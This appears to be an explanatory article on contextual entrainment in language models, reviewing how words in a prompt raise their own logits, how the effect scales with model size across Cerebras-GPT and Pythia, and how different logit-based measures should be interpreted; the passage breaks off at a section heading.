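# Opposing scaling trends for semantic filtering and mechanical copying in language models

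## Contextual entrainment: how a word in the prompt becomes a likelier answer

Contextual entrainment is the tendency of a language model to give a word a higher score as the next word of its output because that word appeared earlier in the prompt, even if the word is irrelevant. For example, a competent model ranks "Berlin" first after the text "The capital of Germany is". If the text is instead "Calculator. The capital of Germany is", the model will normally still rank "Berlin" first, but it will give "Calculator" a higher score than it did without the added word.

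Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) described and named the effect in *Llama See, Llama Do*. They chose "entrainment" to describe output patterns and disclaim any link to the brain rhythms or conversational habits with the same name. The calculator prompt comes from *Better and Worse with Scale*, in which Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) found that, as models get larger, the effect shrinks after some kinds of text and grows after others.

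Contextual entrainment matters in practice because people rarely give a language model only a question. Search assistants and similar systems add retrieved documents, tool outputs and earlier messages to the prompt, and some of that text is irrelevant to the user's question. If each word in that text becomes more likely to appear in the output just because it is in the prompt, the size of the effect is worth measuring.

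### Scores and probabilities

A language model continues text one token at a time. Tokens are the units into which it cuts text, either whole words or pieces of longer ones: "Abuja", the capital of Nigeria, begins with the token "Abu" in Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta. For any prompt, the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. That score is the token's logit. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

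$$P(t) = \frac{e^{\ell(t)}}{\sum_{v} e^{\ell(v)}}$$

Here $\ell(t)$ is the logit of token $t$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, and a token whose logit is 5 higher is about 150 times as probable.

Most of the experiments compare the same token with and without some text in front of the question. Write $q$ for the question (the query) and $c$ for the text in front of it (the context). The logit shift of a token is then

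$$\Delta_t = \ell(t \mid c, q) - \ell(t \mid q)$$

Researchers usually track two tokens. The gold answer is the correct next token ("Berlin" in the example), and the distractor is the wrong token that the context introduces ("Calculator"). The margin is the gold answer's logit minus the distractor's under the same prompt.

A token's log-probability is the logarithm of $P(t)$, which works out as its logit minus the logarithm of the sum in the formula. It can therefore fall because competitors have risen, even if the token's own logit has not moved. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, use it to restate the definition exactly. Contextual entrainment holds if, for every token $w$ that occurs in the context,

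$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(w \mid c, q) - \log P(w \mid q)\right] > 0$$

where the expectation runs over pairs of contexts and queries. So the claim concerns the average, and a particular prompt may go the other way.

Niu and colleagues ran a close relative of the calculator prompt many times over, with one random word in front of questions about capital cities. In Llama-3.1-8B the random word's logit rose on average from 3.59 to 8.68, while the right capital's logit slipped from 18.44 to 17.29. The margin shrank from 14.85 to 8.61. In probabilities, the random word went from about 0.003% to 0.2%, a sixtyfold rise, and the right capital from 82% to 74%. (A rise of 5.09 logits would multiply a small probability by about 160 if no other logit moved. Others did move, and averages over many prompts need not obey the formula anyway.)

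The right answer lost 8 percentage points of probability, while the random distractor gained only 0.2, so nearly all of the lost probability went to untracked tokens. A rise in the distractor's probability is the characteristic sign of entrainment, but the distractor need not gain most of what the right answer loses.

This is possible because a gold answer can lose probability when a competitor's logit rises or when its own falls. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) separate the two effects for the Germany query in *The Intrusion Pathway*. Putting "Calculator." before the query lowers the logit of "Berlin" by only 0.2, whereas "Computers are useful." lowers it by 1.1. They point out that promoting a distractor can explain why the right answer loses probability, but cannot by itself explain why that answer's own logit drops.

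### Where the scores come from

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its size is the number of parameters it has. Llama-3.1-8B has about eight billion. The parameters store what the model learned in training, including the fact that Berlin is the capital of Germany. Researchers call this stored or parametric knowledge and contrast it with the context, which the model receives only when someone sends the prompt.

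Attention heads carry information from earlier words of the prompt to the point of prediction. Each head takes a weighted mixture of information from the preceding positions and adds it to the computation at the current one. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. Niu and colleagues traced most of the entrainment to a small share of them, the entrainment heads.

Stored knowledge and context both affect the same logits. When the prompt is "Calculator. The capital of Germany is", "Berlin" gets a high logit because of the model's parameters together with the word "Germany", and "Calculator" gets a higher logit than usual because it appears in the context. Softmax computes probabilities from the logit values alone, regardless of what raised them.

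### Four kinds of context

For their main experiment, Niu and colleagues needed many questions with short, known answers. They took them from LRE, a collection of more than 10,000 facts that accompanied *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), a study of how models retrieve relations such as "capital of". Each fact has a source, a relation and a target (Canada, capital, Ottawa). Sentence templates turn each fact into either a statement or a question with its answer left off.

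The main experiment uses 15 of the collection's 47 relations. Niu and colleagues left out relations so obscure that the models' scores for the right answer were mostly noise, such as the arch-enemies of superheroes, and linguistic and bias-related relations that had little to do with distraction. The results therefore concern questions that the models have a fair chance of getting right.

Each query follows one of four kinds of context, separated by a single space. The example contexts in the table all precede the query "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", whose gold answer is "orange".

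| Context | What it is | Example | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related | A true statement of the same relation about another subject | "On the inside, bananas are white." | white |
| Irrelevant | A true statement of a relation that shares neither subjects nor answers with the query's | "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | Ottawa |
| Random | One arbitrary word from the Brown corpus, a standard collection of American English | "Promotion" | Promotion |
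| Counterfactual | A related statement with its answer swapped for a false one | "On the inside, bananas are green." | green |

The models were GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, and four from Meta: Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The last is instruction-tuned, meaning that after learning to continue text, it was further trained to follow requests. The others are base models, trained only to continue text.

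Every query appears with and without its context, so each token serves as its own control, and a paired t-test can check whether the average difference is distinguishable from zero. For the related, irrelevant and random contexts, every shift was significant at p < 0.0001. The sizes of the shifts are more informative than these p-values. Each relation could contribute up to 100,000 prompts built from a much smaller set of facts (24 countries, in the case of capitals), so the prompts are far from independent and almost any real difference would pass the test.

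### Distractors rise in every condition

The table gives the average logit shift of the distractor and then of the gold answer for each model Niu and colleagues tested.

| Model | Related | Irrelevant | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | +3.23 / +0.96 | +4.59 / −0.11 | +1.44 / −0.37 |
| Llama-2-7B | +4.10 / +1.19 | +3.05 / −1.06 | +1.89 / −2.18 |
| Llama-2-13B | +3.63 / +0.84 | +3.84 / −0.72 | +3.91 / −1.10 |
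| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.08 / +0.75 | +4.92 / −1.23 | +4.01 / −1.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +3.43 / +1.88 | +4.58 / +0.11 | +4.33 / −0.95 |

The distractor goes up in all fifteen cells. The random column matters most to the argument, because no fact about mangoes or rule of English makes "Promotion" a better continuation than it was before. Niu and colleagues conclude that the effect is "mechanistic", meaning that it occurs regardless of the word's meaning or its relevance to the question.

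Irrelevant and random distractors start with probabilities between 0.001% and 0.05%, which then rise by a factor of 10 to 100. Related distractors start at 0.5% or more, because a word like "white" is at least a colour. Their probabilities rise only four- to sevenfold, to between 2% and 5%, but they still end up much likelier answers than arbitrary words.

In four of the five models, all but Llama-2-7B, the irrelevant distractor's logit rose more than the related one's. This conflicts with part of the summary of the earlier results in *Better and Worse with Scale*, where Kukreja and colleagues say that related and counterfactual contexts produce stronger entrainment than irrelevant and random ones. Their ranking does hold for final probabilities, but mostly because the related words were already more likely before they appeared in the prompt.

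Averages over relations also hide large differences between them. In Llama-3.1-8B, a related statement raises the distractor by 5.73 logits for questions about which tool does a task, but by only 0.58 for questions about the outside colour of a fruit. This is probably because there are few colours, and all of them were plausible answers even without the context. The effect of random words varies less, from 2.46 logits for products and the companies that make them to 5.67 for countries and their largest cities.

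A raw logit shift can overstate how much a token's probability changes. In Llama-2-7B, the gold answer's logit falls by 2.18 after a random word, which would cut its odds about ninefold if no other logit changed. But its average probability only falls from 40% to 32%. Much of the drop in the logit was probably shared by many tokens, and a drop shared equally by all tokens doesn't affect probabilities. The margin avoids this problem because a shift that moves both tokens' logits equally cancels out.

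### Entrainment without a wrong answer

Contextual entrainment can make a word likelier without making the model's answer wrong. When irrelevant context does lead to a wrong answer, the effect is called distraction, an older term that Shi and colleagues introduced in 2023. They added irrelevant sentences to school mathematics problems and found that models began to fail problems they had previously solved. Niu and colleagues give a short example. Llama-3.1-8B confidently completes "Greece is located on the continent of" with "Europe", but when "Japan is in Asia." comes first, its most probable answer becomes "Asia".

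Entrainment is a change in a word's score, and the change can be large even if the word stays well below the top-ranked answer. On held-out questions about capital cities, a related statement moved the distractor from an average rank of 1,757 in the vocabulary to about 37. The correct capital stayed in first place throughout, so the effect could not be seen from the answers alone.

How often the shift does reach the answer depends a good deal on the model. Liu and Chu let models answer freely after a true statement about a different subject, such as "Paris is part of France." before "Which country is Tokyo in?". The accuracy of base Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 79.4% to 44.7%, and that of its instruction-tuned version only from 79.2% to 73.0%. Yet the instruction-tuned version shows entrainment about as strong as the base model's in the logit table above. (Liu and Chu themselves use "distraction"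 for something broader, namely any change, up or down, in the log-probability of a response that does not repeat the context.)

### Entrainment and sequence copying

Olsson and colleagues had already shown in 2022 that when a sequence appears once in the prompt and then starts again, a language model tends to copy the rest of it, even if the sequence is nonsense. If the prompt contains "Category 40 ids node struction" and later "Category 40 ids node", the most probable next token is "struction". The general pattern is [A][B] … [A] → [B], and researchers attribute it to attention heads they call induction heads.

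That kind of copying happens only when [A] appears again. In the calculator prompt, no word before "calculator" recurs in "The capital of Germany is", yet "calculator" still becomes more likely. Niu and colleagues add that meaning affects the strength of entrainment but has little effect on sequence copying.

Entrainment and sequence copying can overlap in practice. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) give the example of a related context, "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". The query repeats nearly all the wording that preceded "Tokyo", and induction relies on this kind of cue, so "Tokyo" may well become likelier through both entrainment and sequence copying. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja and colleagues tested this by removing the earlier matching cue while leaving the copied word in place. Copying weakened but did not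 disappear, and they found that the same heads can do both kinds of copying. The random-word condition is therefore the cleanest measure of entrainment, and shifts after related statements are harder to interpret.

### A related statement can help

The correct answer's logit rises after a related statement in all five models. It falls after irrelevant statements and random words, except after irrelevant statements in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Putting a related statement before the question raises the correct answer's average probability from 39% to 47% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 27% to 43% in the instruction-tuned version.

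Niu and colleagues give the example query "In Argentina, people speak the language of". Without context, Llama-3.1-8B's top continuations include "love" and "football", which complete the sentence reasonably but don't answer the query. When "In Russia, the primary language is Russian" comes first, the top continuations become "Spanish" and related words. The statement about Russia contains no information about Argentina, but it shows that the answer should be a language.

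Even here the distractor gains more than the gold answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, related context narrows the average margin between them from 7.78 to 4.45, even though the gold answer becomes more probable. Both tokens take probability from continuations such as "love" and "football", and the distractor rises faster because it started so much lower. Context therefore appears to help when measured by the gold answer's probability but to hurt when measured by the margin.

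Related context also helps unevenly. It helps most where the question is ambiguous, raising the right answer's probability from 23% to 56% for national languages and from 19% to 51% for currencies. In six of the sixteen relations that Niu and colleagues report separately for Llama-3.1-8B, it lowers the right answer's logit, most of all for stars and their constellations. For landmarks and their continents, the relation closest to the question about Greece, the right answer's probability drops from 36% to 28%.

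The same breakdown complicates the Argentina example. For national languages, an irrelevant true statement helps as much as a related one, again raising the right answer from 23% to 56%, while a random word lowers it slightly. So the improvement in this relation may have little to do with languages. Any plain factual sentence might suggest that more will follow. The results for currencies are closer to what one would expect, with a large gain from related statements and none from irrelevant ones.

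### What "counterfactual" meant at first

The remaining comparison is between a true statement and a false one. Niu and colleagues placed either "Japan is in Asia" or "Japan is in Africa" before the query about Greece, and tracked the logits of "Asia", "Africa" and "Europe". "Africa" had a higher logit after the false statement than "Asia" had after the true one, and its logit had also risen more from its level without context. The pattern was consistent across the models.

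They read this as evidence that a mechanical effect can still respond to meaning. Any word in the prompt becomes a likelier answer, but how much likelier depends partly on what the sentence says. The comparison is a good one because only the last word of the sentence changes. However, "Africa" after "Japan is in" is false, and the model also gives it a low probability, so we can't tell from this design which of the two is responsible for the difference.

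More importantly, the false statement is about Japan, while the question is about Greece. "Japan is in Africa" does not contradict the fact that Greece is in Europe, so a model could be fully confident in everything it has stored about Greece and still show the effect. Niu and colleagues suggest that the result points to a threat from misinformation, but that goes further than the design allows. They measured how much a word in a false sentence becomes a likelier answer, not whether a model accepts a false claim when asked about the subject of that claim.

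Niu and colleagues explicitly distinguish their work from research on knowledge conflict, which examines what a model does when the context disagrees with its stored knowledge. After the context "The capital city of Germany is Moscow", researchers studying knowledge conflict, such as Jin and colleagues (2024), would ask for the capital of Germany or Russia. Niu and colleagues ask for the capital of Nigeria. "Abu", the start of the right answer, still ranked first, but "Berlin" ranked second and "Moscow" fourth. "Berlin" does not occur in the prompt, so the word "Germany" presumably made it more likely, which suggests that context can also promote words merely associated with it.

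Later work changed the meaning of "contextual entrainment". In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja and colleagues put "The capital of Germany is Munich" before the query about Germany's capital. Liu and Chu put "Tokyo is part of France" before a question about Tokyo. Both statements contradict the correct answer, so they would count as knowledge conflict under the original definition.

The difference matters when the distractor's shift is small. If a model gives "Africa" little extra weight in a question about Greece, it is copying less. But if it gives "Munich" little extra weight in a question about Germany, the logit shift alone doesn't show whether the model is copying less or its stored knowledge that the capital is Berlin is counteracting the copying.

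Zheng and Shi avoid the problem by using only true statements about other subjects, which they describe as a weaker but cleaner attack. Such statements still had a sizeable effect on Llama-3.1-8B, which they tested on 2,280 prompts covering 19 kinds of relation. In 1,722 of these prompts, the model favoured the right answer without context, and the added statement cut that answer's margin by at least 0.5 logits. The average cut in those 1,722 prompts was 3.86 logits. The related condition of Niu and colleagues works out at a cut of 3.33 logits for the same model, with no such selection of prompts.

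### The effect of size

Niu and colleagues tested models ranging from 1.5 billion parameters (GPT-2 XL) to 13 billion. Their findings did not differ between the smaller and larger models, which they took as a sign that scale does not much affect the results within that range. They lacked the resources to test Llama-3.1-70B or Llama-3.1-405B and encouraged others to do so.

"No difference in findings" means that the shifts have the same signs, but their sizes differ, as the table above shows. Comparing these models couldn't have shown the effect of parameter count, because GPT-2 XL and the Llamas also differ in training data, vocabulary and much else.

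Only Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B come close to being a controlled pair. From the smaller model to the larger, the distractor's shift falls from 4.10 to 3.63 under related context, but rises from 3.05 to 3.84 under irrelevant context and from 1.89 to 3.91 under random words. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give some reason to doubt that size makes no difference.

To find a trend, researchers need a model family, meaning models of several sizes built and trained to one recipe, and a curve to fit to the results. The usual curve is a power law:

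$$E(N) = a \cdot N^{b}$$

In the power law $E = aN^b$, $N$ is the number of parameters and $E$ is the effect, for instance the distractor's logit shift. Taking logarithms gives $\log E = \log a + b \log N$, so a power law plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes is a straight line with slope $b$. A model ten times as large shows about twice the effect if $b = 0.3$, about half if $b = -0.3$, and the same effect if $b = 0$. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja and colleagues fitted a separate line for each of the four contexts.

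## The two opposite trends with model size

In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja and colleagues find that larger models raise a distractor's logit less when it comes from a false statement or from a true statement of the same kind as the query, but more when it comes from an unrelated statement or is a single random word. From the smallest model they tested to the largest, the logit shift after a false statement falls to about a quarter of its size, while the shift after a random word more than doubles.

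### Models and prompts

The main results come from Cerebras-GPT (Dey, Gosal and colleagues, 2023), a family of seven base models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) designed the second family, Pythia, to study how models change with size and training. Liu and Chu object that both families are old.

Both families were trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text. The Cerebras-GPT models used about 20 tokens per parameter, from 2.2 billion tokens for the smallest model to 257 billion for the largest. Every Pythia model used the same 300 billion tokens. A Cerebras-GPT exponent therefore reflects the combined effect of increasing model size and training text, while a Pythia exponent comes closer to the effect of size alone.

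The prompts follow the design of Niu and colleagues, except for a change to the counterfactual context. They total 4,265,204, with 1.01 to 1.13 million for each of the four kinds of context.

That change affects how to interpret the results, because the false statement now repeats the query and completes it wrongly. A full prompt reads "The capital of Germany is Munich. The capital of Germany is". This is also an ideal cue for sequence copying, since the same words appear just before, followed by "Munich". Related contexts, such as "The capital of France is Paris.", often nearly match the query's wording. Irrelevant contexts, such as "Dolphins are mammals.", and random ones, such as "Telescope.", contain almost nothing that matches it.

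For each model and context, Kukreja and colleagues averaged the logit shifts of the distractor and the gold answer. They then fitted the power law by linear regression on the logarithms. Each line is fitted to seven points for Cerebras-GPT and six for Pythia, regardless of how many prompts went into the averages.

### The exponents

The table gives the scaling exponent of the distractor's logit shift, with its 95% confidence interval in brackets.

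| Context | Cerebras-GPT | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | −0.330 (−0.438 to −0.223) | −0.258 (−0.273 to −0.244) |
| Related | −0.135 (−0.159 to −0.111) | −0.089 (−0.143 to −0.034) |
| Irrelevant | +0.091 (+0.052 to +0.130) | +0.078 (+0.050 to +0.106) |
| Random | +0.217 (+0.136 to +0.298) | +0.156 (+0.091 to +0.222) |

None of the eight intervals includes zero, and the four contexts rank in the same order in both families. The lines also fit well, with R² ranging from 0.84 for related contexts to 0.998 for counterfactual contexts, both in Pythia.

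The intervals measure only how far a few points scatter around a line. Each model size was trained only once, so the intervals don't include the variation between training runs. A second 13-billion-parameter model trained from a different random start might give a somewhat different shift.

All four exponents are closer to zero in Pythia, possibly because part of the Cerebras-GPT trend comes from the extra training text rather than the extra parameters. The intervals overlap in every row, though, so the difference could also be noise.

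The raw shifts at the two ends of each family show how large the changes are.

| Context | Cerebras-GPT, 111M to 13B | Pythia, 410M to 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 9.69 to 2.30 | 4.85 to 2.06 |
| Related | 7.06 to 3.90 | 4.78 to 3.69 |
| Irrelevant | 3.02 to 4.61 | 2.09 to 2.72 |
| Random | 0.82 to 1.97 | 1.68 to 2.78 |

In the smallest Cerebras-GPT model, a false statement raises its distractor's logit about twelve times as much as a random word raises its own. In the largest Cerebras-GPT model, the two increases are nearly equal, and in the largest Pythia model, the random word's increase is larger. So which kind of context entrains most depends on the model.

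This helps explain why irrelevant distractors gained more than related ones in four of the five models in Niu and colleagues' earlier experiments. Those models ranged from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, and in Cerebras-GPT, irrelevant contexts overtake related ones between 1.3 and 2.7 billion. But the crossing point can't depend on size alone, since related contexts are still ahead in Pythia at 12 billion.

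The abstract of *Better and Worse with Scale* says the largest models are four times more resistant to counterfactual misinformation than the smallest and twice as prone to copying arbitrary tokens. These figures are ratios of the Cerebras-GPT shifts in the table (4.2 and 2.4). The Pythia ratios are 2.4 and 1.7, over a much narrower range of sizes.

The "four times" figure also depends on the unit. A shift of 9.69 logits multiplies a token's odds against a competitor whose logit stays the same by about 16,000, and a shift of 2.30 multiplies them by 10. For random words, the multiplier rises from 2.3 to 7.2.

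### Two versions of the Pythia results

The Pythia figures above come from the April 2026 preprint, which starts at 410 million parameters. Kukreja and colleagues published the study in July in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, where the abstract gives the Pythia range as 14 million to 12 billion. The "four times" and "twice" figures are the same in both abstracts, as expected, since they match the Cerebras-GPT results.

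Starting at 14 million parameters widens the Pythia range from a factor of 29 to more than 800, which is a much harder test of whether the points lie on a straight line. Including such small models also makes the definition of size more important, because embedding parameters, which convert tokens to and from the model's internal vectors, make up a large part of them. Pythia-70M has only 19 million parameters without its embeddings. Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving embedding parameters out of the count for most analyses.

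The choice of definition makes little difference for models with 410 million parameters or more. Using the smaller counts in the regression on the preprint's counterfactual shifts changes the exponent from −0.26 to −0.24. The two definitions could give noticeably different slopes if the fit included much smaller models.

### Working out one exponent

The random-word exponent for Cerebras-GPT is easy to reproduce. Here $x$ is the base-10 logarithm of the number of parameters, and $y$ is the base-10 logarithm of the distractor's average shift.

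| Model | Shift | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111M | 0.82 | 8.05 | −0.09 |
| 256M | 0.89 | 8.41 | −0.05 |
| 590M | 0.87 | 8.77 | −0.06 |
| 1.3B | 1.28 | 9.11 | 0.11 |
| 2.7B | 1.76 | 9.43 | 0.25 |
| 6.7B | 1.93 | 9.83 | 0.29 |
| 13B | 1.97 | 10.11 | 0.29 |

The slope of the best-fitting line is

$$b = \frac{\sum (x - \bar{x})(y - \bar{y})}{\sum (x - \bar{x})^2} \approx \frac{0.73}{3.37} \approx 0.22$$

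where $\bar{x} = 9.10$ and $\bar{y} = 0.105$ are the averages of the two columns. The line passes through that average point, which fixes the other constant at $a \approx 0.013$. The fitted law is then roughly

$$E(N) = 0.013 \cdot N^{0.22}$$

A model ten times as large should therefore show a shift $10^{0.22} \approx 1.65$ times as large. The 1.3B model has a shift of 1.28, so the law predicts about 2.1 for the 13B model, and the measured value is 1.97. For the other contexts, the same tenfold increase in size multiplies the shift by 1.23 (irrelevant), 0.73 (related) and 0.47 (counterfactual).

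However, the shift in this column is flat up to 590 million parameters, doubles by 2.7 billion, and then barely changes, which doesn't look much like a steady climb. The irrelevant and counterfactual shifts also level off at 2.7 billion parameters. From there to 13 billion, the irrelevant shift goes from 4.67 to 4.61 and the counterfactual shift from 2.46 to 2.30. Only the related shift keeps falling clearly, from 4.54 to 3.90. With seven points, a high R² isn't enough to distinguish a power law from a change that is largely over by 2.7 billion parameters.

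Pythia is better evidence for a continuing trend. Between 2.8 and 12 billion parameters, its random-word shift still rises from 2.25 to 2.78, and its counterfactual shift falls from 2.93 to 2.06. Neither family provides direct evidence about models above 13 billion parameters, so extrapolating to them would be a guess.

Factors other than size also affect the shift. After a random word, the distractor gains 1.93 logits in Cerebras-GPT 6.7B and 2.36 in Pythia 6.9B. Niu and colleagues measured gains of 1.89 in Llama-2-7B and 4.01 in Llama-3.1-8B. The four models are similar in size, but the largest shift is about twice the smallest. That difference is bigger than the fitted law gives for a tenfold increase in parameters.

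### The gap between the two tokens

A distractor's rise does less harm if the gold answer rises too, so Kukreja and colleagues also subtracted the gold answer's shift from the distractor's. The difference is how much the context reduces the gold answer's margin over the distractor.

After a related statement, the gap between the distractor's shift and the gold answer's in Cerebras-GPT narrows from 5.71 logits at 111M parameters to 0.55 at 13B. The distractor's shift drops from 7.06 to 3.90, while the gold answer's grows from 1.35 to 3.34. In larger models, a sentence about the capital of France is thus less distracting and more useful for answering a question about the capital of Germany.

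After a random word, the gap widens from 0.73 to 2.18. Most of the widening comes from the distractor's logit, since the gold answer's logit changes little at any size (+0.10 at 111M, −0.21 at 13B). The gold answer's logit is still at least 5.5 higher than the random word's in every model.

The other two contexts split the same way. The gap grows from 2.97 to 4.44 after irrelevant statements and shrinks from 6.50 to 1.07 after false ones. A drift common to all logits cancels out of the gap, so the change in the gap is stronger evidence for opposite trends than the distractor's shift alone.

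Kukreja and colleagues describe the gold answer's shift as growing modestly with scale in all four conditions, but their Cerebras-GPT figures show this growth only for related contexts. After a false statement, the gold answer gains 3.20 logits in the smallest model and 1.23 in the largest. So after "The capital of Germany is Munich", larger models boost both "Berlin" and "Munich" less than smaller models do, and the difference is much bigger for "Munich".

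The Pythia gaps warrant more caution because the preprint's numbers for them are inconsistent. If the averages cover the same prompts, the gap must equal the difference between the two average shifts. It does for Cerebras-GPT, to within rounding. For Pythia-410M after a related statement, the listed shifts are 4.78 and 3.32, a difference of 1.46, but the listed gap is 2.41.

If we subtract the listed Pythia shifts, the gap still widens with model size after random words (from 1.39 to 2.42) and irrelevant statements (from 1.76 to 2.37). After false statements, it closes and then reverses, and the 12B model boosts the right answer by 1.28 logits more than the wrong one. For related statements, the preprint reports a smooth narrowing from 2.41 to 0.74, but subtraction gives an irregular series of 1.46, 0.93, 0.42, 1.31, 0.24 and 0.86. This discrepancy doesn't affect the exponents for the distractor's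 shift, because they don't depend on the gap.

### The distractor's starting point

A shift can shrink because the score with the context falls or because the score without it rises, so Kukreja and colleagues checked the scores without context for both tokens. Without context, the gold answer's logit grows with model size at almost the same rate in all four sets of prompts, with exponents between +0.129 and +0.134 in Cerebras-GPT. They infer that the four sets are equally difficult, so the diverging trends must come from the contexts.

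The paper reports no consistent trend with model size for distractors without context, with R² below 0.25 in every condition. Its table contradicts this for counterfactual distractors. Without context, the false answer's logit is 3.65 in the 111M model, 5.97 in the 1.3B model and 6.19 in the 13B model. A regression on all seven values gives an exponent of about +0.14 and an R² of about 0.83. The logits of random and irrelevant distractors don't rise like this, which rules out a general upward drift.

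The likely reason is that the false answers are plausible. Munich is a large German city, so a model that has learned more about Germany may well give "Munich" a higher score after "The capital of Germany is" before anyone suggests it.

The higher starting point accounts for part of the headline result. The counterfactual shift falls by 7.39 logits from the smallest Cerebras-GPT model to the largest. About 2.5 of those logits come from the higher starting point and about 4.9 from a lower score with the false statement present (13.35 down to 8.49). In Pythia, the starting point accounts for a little over a quarter of the fall. The downward trend remains after accounting for the starting point, but about a third of the apparent growth in resistance in Cerebras-GPT, the source of the "four times" figure, reflects that higher starting point rather than a weaker response to the false statement.

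### Two processes that both grow

Kukreja and colleagues explain the opposite signs by two processes that both strengthen as models get larger. Pattern matching, or mechanical copying, raises a token's score because the token occurred in the prompt. Semantic filtering reduces the influence of context that conflicts with what the model has stored or doesn't answer the query. Filtering acts only on meaningful content, so it doesn't offset the growth of copying when the context is a bare "Calculator." With "The capital of Germany is Munich", filtering grows faster than copying, so the distractor's shift shrinks.

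This account fits the order of the exponents. The steepest fall with model size occurs when the context contradicts a stored fact, and a milder fall occurs when the context is only on the same topic. The steepest rise occurs when the context is a single word.

Irrelevant statements fit less neatly, and Kukreja and colleagues explain them in two incompatible ways. In one place they suggest that even a grammatical sentence on another subject partly engages the filter, which would explain why the exponent is +0.09 rather than +0.22. Elsewhere they say that irrelevant contexts lack semantic content and so don't engage it at all. But "Dolphins are mammals" is as meaningful as "The capital of France is Paris". The contexts with falling shifts all bear on the query's topic, and often repeat its wording.

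The evidence for both processes is behavioural, because Kukreja and colleagues measured the models' output scores and did not examine the circuits that produce them. Two separate processes could explain the opposite trends, but the trends could also arise without them.

The sizes of the shifts are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the account, in which filtering only subtracts from copying. In that case, a false statement should never raise its distractor's score by more than a random word raises its own. In Cerebras-GPT it does so at every model size, and the difference is largest in the smallest model (9.69 against 0.82). The false statement must therefore add something to the distractor's score beyond the effect of the word simply appearing. The downward trend might then mean that this extra boost shrinks as models grow, even if the filter doesn't get stronger.

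Repeated wording is an obvious possible cause of the boost. If a small model has learned little about Germany, not much would keep it from repeating the sentence in its prompt. One could test this by stating the same falsehood in different words, such as "Munich is where Germany has its capital", and checking whether the shift still falls as steeply with model size.

Kukreja and colleagues cite *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, by Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), to support the claim that pattern matching grows with scale. The study's prompts contained worked examples with flipped labels, such as positive film reviews marked "negative". Small models mostly kept labelling new cases correctly, while large ones followed the flipped examples. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with every label flipped.

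This supports the claim that pattern matching grows with model size, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that filtering grows too, since the flipped labels are also false content that conflicts with what the model has stored. The two studies differ in how much evidence they put in the prompt. Kukreja and colleagues used one false sentence about one fact, whereas Wei and colleagues gave 16 examples of each label, and when every label was flipped, the examples all followed the same new rule. A larger model could plausibly discount the single sentence and still pick up the rule.

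## What a larger logit shift says about a model's answers

Putting a random word in the prompt raises that word's logit by 0.82 in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model and by 1.97 in the largest. A model's answer depends on how the logits compare after the shift, so a larger shift doesn't necessarily make the model more likely to answer with the random word. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, when the random word is in the prompt, the right answer is on average further ahead of it in the largest model than in the smallest.

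### Logits have no fixed zero

A model's predictions don't determine its logits. If we add the same constant $k$ to every logit, the softmax formula gives

$$\frac{e^{\ell(t)+k}}{\sum_v e^{\ell(v)+k}} = \frac{e^k\, e^{\ell(t)}}{e^k \sum_v e^{\ell(v)}} = P(t)$$

so every probability stays the same. The constant can also differ between prompts. Suppose all the logits after "Calculator. The capital of Germany is" were 2 higher, while those after the bare query stayed put. The model would make exactly the same predictions for both prompts, but the logit shift of "Calculator" would be 2 higher, and so would the shift of every other token.

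The margin doesn't have this problem. For a gold answer $g$ and a distractor $d$ under the same prompt,

$$m = \ell(g) - \ell(d) = \log \frac{P(g)}{P(d)}$$

Adding the same constant to both logits doesn't change the margin between them, so the predictions determine the margin with and without the context, and therefore how much the context changes it.

A model's logit shifts are definite numbers, but many tokens may share part of a shift. For example, in Niu and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B on questions about the inside colour of a fruit, a random word lowers the right answer's logit by 0.99 on average, yet that answer's average probability rises slightly, from 12% to 14%.

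In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to experiments that copy internal activations from one prompt to another, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call a single logit a "somewhat unprincipled" measure for this reason. They add that it tends to work in practice. One remedy they mention is to shift the logits so that they average zero over the vocabulary, but they most trust the difference between two logits.

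### Four ways to measure the effect

| Measure | What it tracks | Do the predictions fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Logit shift | How far the context moves one token's raw score | No |
| Log-probability change | By what factor the context multiplies one token's probability | Yes |
| Change in margin | How far the context moves the odds between the gold answer and the distractor | Yes |
| Final margin | What those odds are with the context present | Yes |

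The log-probability change equals the logit shift minus the change in $\log \sum_v e^{\ell(v)}$. It therefore depends on every token in the vocabulary, and a table that lists only two tokens is not enough to calculate it. Liu and Chu use this measure, averaged over all the tokens of a sentence, so their figures are not on the same scale as the logit shifts of Kukreja and colleagues.

Log-probability also has a weakness, because it barely changes once an answer is nearly certain. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives the example of a token whose probability goes from 99% to 99.9999%. Its logit has to rise by 9.22 if the other logits stay fixed, but its log-probability rises by only 0.01. This matters for gold answers that a model already knows well, but hardly matters for a random word whose probability starts close to zero.

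Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a change in the margin between two answers may come from a change in either answer's score, so they recommend checking the two scores separately. The margin also leaves out the rest of the vocabulary, so a context could push both answers far down the ranking without changing the margin.

### The random word, worked through

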